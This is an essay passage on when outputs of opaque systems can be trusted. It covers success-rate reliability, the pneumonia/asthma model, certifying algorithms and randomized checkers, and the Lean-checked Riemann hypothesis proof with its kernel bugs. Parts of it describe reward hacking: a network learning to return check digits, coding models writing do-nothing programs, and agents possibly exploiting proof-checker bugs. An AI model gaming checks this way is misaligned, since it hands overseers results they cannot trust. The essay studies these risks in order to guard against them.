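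The obvious response is to use smaller groups, but it is hard to know when to stop dividing. The 1,000 scans could be divided by age, then by breast density, then by hospital, until each group contained only a few women. James Beebe's statistical rule is, roughly, to keep dividing the cases as long as doing so changes the success rate. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability equivalent to truth, because the groups become so narrow that the outputs in each are all right or all wrong. In the second case, the clinician would have to know whether an output was correct before she could tell which group it belonged to, but that is what she wanted the record to help her judge.

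Philosophers who want an exact definition of justified belief need an answer to the grouping objection, and Kampa notes that it may be a problem for every major theory of justification. A hospital can manage without a full answer. Before they see the results, its staff can choose groups based on features that might plausibly affect the program and that they will know when they use it, such as the type of machine. Each group has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. If the figure for one machine is 70%, they shouldn't hide it in an average. This method won't reveal differences that nobody thought to look for, so the grouping objection still applies to those.

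The failure of the first Ariane 5 launch shows how much can depend on which past uses count as a system's record. The rocket's guidance software came from the Ariane 4, a different rocket, where it had worked properly. On the Ariane 5, a measure of horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software was converting it to. About 37 seconds after lift-off, the rocket went so far off course that it destroyed itself.

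*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to an objection from Paul Humphreys about rare but serious errors. A success rate counts all mistakes equally, so if a program that police use to identify suspects is almost always right but names one innocent person, the rate barely changes. Humphreys thinks that such an error can still be a good reason to stop calling the program reliable. Durán answers that these errors happen when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, as when nobody properly checked that the Ariane 4 software suited the Ariane 5. This explanation fits the rocket well, but a program can also make a rare and terrible mistake on exactly the kind of case it was tested on. It may then be better to say that the program is reliable, but that nobody should arrest a person based on its output alone.

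### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for reading a model as well as testing it comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues described two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

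The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it could have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

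The rule-based system revealed the pattern, although people often tell this as a story about a neural network's mistake. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned it too. They were confident of this in the 2015 paper, but Caruana (2017) wrote in his slides that the network "probably" did. They could have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they didn't know what *other* dangerous patterns these might contain, and chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing the weight.

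London replies that the prediction was biased only if the model was supposed to estimate risk before treatment. As an estimate of who would die under normal care, it was correct, and a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than the normal care. He concludes that people should work out what question their data can answer, test the model on that question and use the model only to answer it. Caruana seems to agree with much of this. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

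London is right that the model was predicting something different from what the doctors wanted to know. But an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this. The researchers tested their models on 4,352 patients kept out of training, and hospitals had presumably given the asthma patients in that group the same intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored well. A trial that used the model to decide who went home might have exposed the problem, but only after putting patients in danger.

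Someone could have found the asthma problem more safely from outside by entering the same patient's details into the network twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predictions. That requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but someone has to think of testing asthma. The readable rules revealed a problem the researchers hadn't been looking for. A more modern interpretable model they trained later also linked chest pain and heart disease with lower risk. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule-based system had learned no rules about either, so nobody had noticed.

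The case therefore supports London's claim that people need to test a model for the exact decision they will use it to make. It also supports Caruana's view that readable models are useful, because reading them can help people decide what to test.

### The case for interpretable medical AI

Hatherley and colleagues argue that London puts too much weight on accuracy. Their first point is that clinicians may care about other things. In one study they cite, some users thought a program didn't need to be very accurate as long as it drew a pathologist's attention to suspicious areas of an image. Clinicians might also refuse to use an opaque system, in which case its accuracy would help nobody. Even if they refused only out of prejudice, developers would have a reason to build something they would accept.

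People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it do well. Experts are especially likely to do this, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque. Some argue that this dislike may be reasonable, because a program's output helps patients only through what doctors do with it.

A less accurate system could lead to more correct decisions if people follow it more often. As a hypothetical example, suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, and an opaque program is right 95% of the time but they follow it in only 60% of cases. If their choice of when to follow it is unrelated to whether it is right, they will make the correct decision in 89% of cases (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80). With an interpretable program that is right 92% of the time and that they follow in 90% of cases, they would be correct in 90.8%. But if training persuaded them to follow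 the opaque program in 80% of cases, they would be correct in 92%, which is better than with the interpretable one.

So this objection depends on how doctors behave, and it doesn't show that interpretable systems are usually better for patients. Doctors might also follow an interpretable program when they shouldn't, because its reasons look convincing. London warns that being able to read a model can make people overconfident about what it can do.

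Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The pneumonia data give her some support. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed a set of 14,199 patients on which the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02. Their modern interpretable model beat it by about 0.014 and also did better than the two more opaque methods they tried. The patients' records had 46 features with familiar names, such as age and heart rate. Building a readable model from the pixels of a mammogram is harder, although Rudin and a co-author point to some successes with images.

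A hospital should normally choose an interpretable model if it is as accurate as the opaque one, and London's charge of lethal prejudice doesn't apply in that case. His argument is strong when the opaque model is more accurate, but only if that advantage persists when the hospital's doctors use the model. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban opaque systems, and London objects to a *blanket* preference for simple ones. Both positions allow a hospital to try the two systems with its own doctors and see which group of patients does better.

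## How can an answer be checked without opening the system that produced it?

A hospital needs many patients and often several years to compare two risk programs. But a person can check some answers individually as they arrive, such as by multiplying the proposed factors of 8,051. The system's past record then hardly matters. Computer scientists have found ways to design programs so that more of their answers can be checked this way.

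### Answers that come with a witness

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, and the user usually can't tell whether y is right. A certifying algorithm, as described in *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), also returns a witness w, extra information that makes y easy to check. A separate checker program examines x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is the correct answer for x.

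Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. The program returns 18, with the numbers 4 and −5 as its witness. The checker does two pieces of arithmetic:

- 252 = 18 × 14 and 198 = 18 × 11, so 18 divides both numbers.
- 252 × 4 − 198 × 5 = 1,008 − 990 = 18, so no larger number divides both.

The second step works because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 252 × 4 and 198 × 5, and therefore divides their difference, which is 18. So no common divisor can be larger than 18.

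A faulty program can't get a wrong answer past both steps. If it returned 6, the answer would pass the first step but have no witness for the second, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. If it returned 36, the answer would pass the second step, since 252 × 8 − 198 × 10 = 36, but fail the first, because 36 doesn't divide 198.

Negative answers need witnesses too. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together. If a program answers that this is possible, the seating plan is the witness. If it answers that this is impossible, the host might suspect that the program stopped searching too early. A good witness would be three guests who are all enemies, or any ring with an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, but with an odd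 number, the last would share a table with the first, who is an enemy. This example is adapted from the main one used by McConnell and colleagues. The host only has to see that this ring makes the seating impossible, and doesn't have to know that every impossible case contains such a ring.

The most important property of a checker is soundness, which means that it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever witness comes with it. If the checker is sound, a program that is full of mistakes, or even malicious, can at worst fail to produce an answer that passes. If the program returns a right answer with a bad witness, the checker will reject it, so the user loses a correct answer but isn't misled.

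In the lecture *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn (2014) points out that a company could even keep its program secret and publish only the checker. A user can accept an answer that a sound checker has passed, whatever makes the system opaque. The user does need to understand why the witness proves the answer, but that depends on the problem, such as one about divisors or dinner guests, and not on the program.

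Someone still has to check the checker. Durán and Formanek admitted that they couldn't say where their chain of methods for checking other methods ends. Mehlhorn's chain is short. Until 2011 he thought people could trust checkers because they were simple. Since then he and his colleagues have proved some of them correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. A person who relies on such a checker mainly has to trust Isabelle's small core, called its kernel.

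A checker's simplicity may not be enough to make it reliable. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system, and one proposal is for each program to carry a proof that it is safe. *Keel* (2026) tests two checkers for these proofs on about 64 million deliberately altered ones. One checker's developers had proved it sound, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same inputs exposed five bugs in the other checker, two of which no other method had found.

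### Checking with coin tosses

Some checks are cheap only if the user accepts a small chance of error. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns C as the product. Repeating the work by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a much cheaper test in the 1970s:

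1. Toss a coin n times to make a list, r, of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final lists match, and otherwise reject it.

If C is correct, the lists always match. Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about three million multiplications when n is 1,000.

A small example shows how the test can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but suppose the program returns C with 21 in place of 20. If r is (0, 1), steps 2 and 3 give (10, 20) and (10, 21), and the test rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (4, 10), and the test wrongly accepts C. Of the four possible lists, the test catches the error only with the two that have a 1 in second place.

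The chance of missing an error is never worse than a half, even for huge matrices. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that isn't zero, in some row i and column j. The test misses the error only if D multiplied by r gives nothing but zeros. The ith number in that result is

d × rⱼ + s

where rⱼ is the coin toss for column j and s depends only on the other tosses. Imagine making that one toss last, when s is already fixed. If s is zero, a toss of 1 gives d, which isn't zero. If s isn't zero, a toss of 0 gives s. Either way, at least one of the two equally likely results exposes the error.

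Each round uses fresh coin tosses that don't depend on earlier ones, so the chance that a wrong answer passes all k rounds is at most (1/2)ᵏ. Twenty rounds bring that chance below one in a million and take about 60 million multiplications, still far fewer than a billion.

From 1988, Manuel Blum and his co-authors developed checkers of this kind for many other problems. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* says these checkers give high confidence, not absolute certainty. The confidence doesn't depend on the kind of mistakes the program makes, because the uncertainty comes from the coin tosses. But the program has to fix C before the checker tosses the coins. If it had r in advance, it could return a matrix that was wrong almost everywhere and still passed.

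### When a system learns to pass the check

People have checked multiplication by "casting out nines" for centuries. They add up the digits of each number, repeatedly if necessary, until one digit is left. For 83 × 97, this gives 2 and 7, whose product is 14, which reduces to 5. The correct answer, 8,051, also reduces to 5, so it passes. The check catches about eight in nine random wrong answers, which is more than a single round of Freivalds's test guarantees, but repeating it doesn't catch any more. The wrong answer 8,015 passes every time because it has the same digits as 8,051.

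That is tolerable if errors are accidental, but much worse if the check is also used to train the system. Suppose a developer trains a network to multiply by rewarding every answer that passes. The network can get the full reward for 83 × 97 by returning 5. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever is rewarded, and a single digit may be much easier to learn than a product. A check that caught eight in nine accidental errors could then catch none. Freivalds's test would be safer for training, but only if the developer drew a new r each time. If the developer reused one list, the network could learn to give wrong answers that passed with that list.

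A wrong answer can also pass when the checker is perfect but the requirement is incomplete. A sorting program should return the numbers it received, in ascending order. If the checker tests only the order, a program that returns nothing but zeros will pass. The self-certification article avoids this by requiring a witness that records where in the original list each number came from. The checker can then quickly confirm that no number is missing. Since this witness depends only on the definition of sorting, one checker works for every sorting program.

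Software in general is harder to check because developers rarely write down everything a program should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs that break these unwritten rules rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for. A crash is easy to detect, but a shop's website can charge the wrong customer without crashing. If a company rewarded a coding model only for programs that didn't crash, the model might learn to write programs that do very little.

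### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

In October 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, answered an old question in a way that outsiders could check completely. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that software uses for digital signatures. A mathematical scrambling function had turned a 20-byte number, called a seed, into part of each curve's definition. Anyone could confirm that a curve followed from its seed. But according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could secretly break.

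The NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started from a computer's clock. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude had this solution in under 30 minutes. The Anthropic employee who gave Claude the problem did not mention the usual, mistaken explanation that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

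*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) explains how Filippo Valsorda checked this. Valsorda, who had announced a prize for the answer three years earlier, wrote a short program with his own version of the procedure. The program checks the witness, a start time of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, by starting the generator from that time and taking 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for a curve called P-256.

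Coincidence can be ruled out. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 candidates for each second would make fewer than 10¹² numbers. There are more than 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of hitting a particular one by luck is below one in 10³⁶. Nobody has to trust Claude, Anthropic or anyone's memory of the 1990s, which matters because the insider's story was wrong.

The check doesn't explain why the standard contains only about half of the acceptable seeds that the procedure produces, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions. He used a separate calculation to assess whether the agency could have planted a weakness. The best-known proposal for planting one needed about 70 bits of freedom, a choice among 2⁷⁰ seeds. Choosing any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have given the agency barely 30 bits, or about a billion options.

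### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Engineers often test software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it fails. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that went beyond such testing. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

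OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how Anthropic automatically turned existing fuzz tests into exact mathematical statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the test program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

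The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them because a proof assistant called Rocq checks every step, as Isabelle did for Mehlhorn's checkers. The proof is the witness, so it doesn't matter how Claude found it or how many attempts failed first.

Rocq establishes less than the overall safety of these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits. The proofs cover 239 test entry points, and a library may contain other code that those tests never reach. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design much less common in deployed computers than x86. A compiler produces different instructions for x86, so the proofs don't automatically carry over. Such proofs are possible for x86 too. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal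 Verification*, announced one for a complete program eight days after the Anthropic project.

The model of the processor can itself be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a different project, in which AI agents helped verify a small operating system on RISC-V. The researchers didn't inspect the agents' proofs, because Rocq checked them. But the researchers did find a bug in the RISC-V model on which their theorems depend.

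The largest gap is between running without failure and producing correct output. Claude proved that the test programs would exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A compression library could meet that standard and still corrupt every file. Claude also proved that Linux's code for one compression format follows the published specification, which is much closer to what a user wants.

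In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that stating the right specification becomes the hard part as AI makes proofs easier to produce. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in this claim, but the 123 libraries support it. Rocq can guarantee that a statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to read the statement and decide whether it is the one they care about.

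### Designs that need a laboratory

Nobody can yet prove from a design that a protein will bind its target, so someone has to make the protein and test it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports such laboratory tests for five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (about 11%) bound their targets.

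A laboratory can do well with answers that are right 11% of the time, though that rate would make a diagnostic program useless. The test separates the 35 correct answers from the rest, and each wrong answer means only one failed experiment. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 11% with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The rate also depends on the task. When OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 designs (70%) bound.

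The laboratory test is a strong check, but it can report binding where there is none. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for one target and only one was for another, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). If the test wrongly reported binding for just 1% of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 would be false, so a single success would be worth retesting. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. Later tests would have to show that a protein is stable, safe and active in the body, and that it doesn't stick to other things.

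### Which outputs can people check, and when?

People can check some outputs immediately, such as the common divisor with its two multipliers, or Claude's timestamps. For these outputs, the user needs no evidence of how often the system is right, because she can verify the answer before using it.

Other outputs, such as a protein design or a forecast of rain tomorrow, can be checked only later. The delay does little harm if the user can wait. A laboratory, for example, can test a protein long before anyone puts it into a patient. But for the physicians in Durán and Jongsma's example of premature babies, waiting to see whether the infection appears is itself a decision about treatment. The result comes too late to guide that baby's treatment, although it adds to the system's record.

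A third group of outputs, including the breast program's score of 2.9%, can be checked only by statistical testing across many cases. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is another example, since neither a wet day nor a dry one shows that it was wrong.

One system can produce all three kinds of answer. Suppose a hospital's language model calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, predicts that tomorrow's blood test will show low potassium, and estimates a 20% chance that the patient will return within a month. A pharmacist can redo the calculation immediately, and the ward can check the potassium prediction against the test tomorrow. The hospital would have to follow hundreds of similar patients to find out whether 20% was a good estimate.

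## What did the computer check of the Riemann hypothesis proof establish?

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, working with the company's model Claude. Experts certified the proof a day after he released it, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. The experts relied on a computer check like the one used on Claude's proofs about software libraries.

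Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other complex numbers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a single line. This limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is at most about 550, and it sets a limit of the same form for every larger number. Computers had already found trillions of zeros on the line and none off it, but no finite number of checks could rule out an exception further along.

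On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of code for the proof assistant Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the archive as 175,187 files without a single comment. For comparison, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, at 2.5 million lines. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of the proof, which ran past 250,000 pages, but he chose not to publish it. He acknowledged that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

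The archive also contains a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct.

### How the kernel checks a proof

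Lean's kernel checks finished proofs; it doesn't search for them. Each proof is built out of smaller proofs, and the kernel checks that they fit together. Suppose someone has already proved in Lean that the square of any even number is even. Lean treats this proof as a kind of function that takes a number and a proof that the number is even, and returns a proof that the number's square is even. If a user supplies 6 and a proof that 6 is even, the kernel accepts the result as a proof that 36 is even, but it rejects the step if the user instead supplies 6 and a proof that 8 is even. A long proof contains an enormous number of steps like this, along with calculations and steps that replace a term with its definition.

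The steps have to start from axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The first allows a proof to pick a member of any non-empty collection. The second makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, as people do when they call both 1:00 and 13:00 "one o'clock". Users have to check the list of axioms, because if an author added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

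As with the software proofs, it doesn't matter how Claude found the proof. The proof's length also matters less than it would for a human referee, because the kernel applies the same rules to every line.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained what it means to say that a proof has passed Lean. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, he set out four questions that people should ask, especially when an AI wrote the code:

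1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard used Fermat's Last Theorem to show why the statement needs to be read. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He wrote a short Lean statement that seems to express this: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

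That mistake would be discovered when nobody managed to prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If the author had accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true, and Fermat's own seventeenth-century argument would prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and someone would have to read the statement to notice that it wasn't Fermat's Last Theorem. When Claude formalised a proof of the actual theorem in 2026, the only Lean that people at Anthropic wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

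*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that the Riemann hypothesis is also short to state in Lean. The statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Because n starts at 0, the condition on −2(n + 1) excludes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so nobody had adapted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

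The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state formally compared with other theorems. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs were 379 times as long as the statements that people had to read, but those statements contained 218 definitions written specially for them. Four weeks later, experts were still arguing about whether one of the ten results meant what OpenAI said it meant.

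Lean compiles the code by turning it into the detailed form that the kernel checks, and reports an error if any step fails. Compiling a very long proof takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled the Riemann proof without errors and obtained the same exported file.

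Even then, the code might have proved something other than what it appeared to. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and these could in principle change what a familiar name refers to. A line that seems to state the Riemann hypothesis might then state something trivial. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for them. The user, or someone she trusts, first writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated part of the computer and exports it as plain data. Outside that isolated part, it checks that the exported theorem matches the trusted statement and runs the proof through the kernel. Volunteers wrote a file that stated the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem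 matched it.

To guard against a bug in the kernel, volunteers also ran the proof through other checkers, which different programmers had written in different languages. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine. Another, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, although five passed only after he raised its default limit on the number of steps. Two checkers bundled with a recent version of Lean did not process the proof because they lacked support for one type of definition in it, not because they found an error. A newer version of one of them accepted the proof.

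*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo, using Alpöge's published files. Everything compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein also published an explanation of why the formal statements match their usual mathematical meaning.

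Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, for their checks. Although Claude had also found the proof, this wasn't circular, because Claude only operated the checkers. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work. If Claude had misreported a result, other people's runs would have contradicted it.

### A false disproof that passed two checkers

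In July 2026, both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted a proof of something false. It concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI.

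De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, so both programs accepted the false proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan used the kernel bug to write a short proof of a contradiction. This was much more serious than a mistake about one conjecture, because any statement follows from a contradiction, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

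De Moura concluded that checking with independent programs still works, since it took two separate bugs to make it fail, but that people need up-to-date versions of both programs. Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less convinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He would prefer a much smaller kernel, with less room for bugs.

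Paulson is probably right that a smaller kernel is easier to trust. But two days after his post, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes turned up in a deliberate search rather than a published proof, so Paulson's historical claim may still have been correct. But they show that a second checker can catch mistakes that the kernel misses.

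A second checker adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as Goldman pointed out about human experts. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had copied the official design for that part, so its agreement on that step would have been worth nothing. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that nanoda also had a bug at the time, but he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the bug.

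The bugs led to a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug when they found a real proof too difficult. He had never seen an agent do this without being asked, but AI had made such bugs much easier to find. He thought the real solution was a checker proven correct, and Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under his supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a set of theorems, they can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. No interpretation can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept one.

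De Moura (2026) announced con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, about five weeks before Alpöge released his proof. He also explained what con-leche's own proof leaves open: it assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and it depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The software that runs con-leche and the software that runs con-ron are very unlikely to share a bug.

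Claude wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof, so a sceptic may prefer to rely on nanoda, written by Chris Bailey, or lean4lean, written by Mario Carneiro. All three programs accepted the proof. A wrong proof could pass them all only through a flaw in each program or in something they share, such as the logic of Lean. This remains possible, but an ordinary published proof that two or three referees have read leaves much more room for error.

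### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Many other AI results come with both a paper and some Lean code, but the code doesn't always confirm the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these cases (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could have assumed that it did.

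The written argument can also be wrong when the code does prove the main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a "proof" that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative on that range because neither factor is. The chatbot used the correct roots and produced a valid Lean proof, but it was not the proof they had supplied.

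Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper controls a function's behaviour using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and it is proved differently. The researchers argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, though they do not claim it is wrong and they accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is true.

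They also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible text from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. A mathematician can still compare one paper with one Lean file, but the comparison takes expert time, and an accepted Lean proof doesn't replace it.

None of this affects the Riemann proof, because the Lean code wasn't translated from a written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that this leaves only the formal statement to compare with ordinary mathematics. The problem will return as people write explanations of the proof. An error in an explanation wouldn't cast doubt on the hypothesis, but it could mislead a mathematician who used an intermediate result from that explanation.

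### Is a certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results verified in Lean but says accepting them is basically an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, he writes that he doesn't *know* such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

The best reply is that anyone can repeat the check, whereas a patient usually has no way of testing a specialist's diagnosis herself. The Riemann proof is a public file of 7.7 gigabytes, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run a checker on it. A person who distrusts the existing checkers can write another one. Sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, makes this point against the astrophysicist Angela Collier, who had joked that nobody could check such a long proof. On this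 view, formal systems allow a proof's validity to be checked whether or not anyone understands the proof.

Friedman is still right about most people, since few will ever run the checker and the rest are taking somebody's word for the result. Even someone who runs the checker may not understand why it works. But mathematicians have always depended on each other in this way, much like the physicists in Hardwig's example. If mathematicians knew only the theorems whose proofs they had studied, they would know rather few of the theorems they use.

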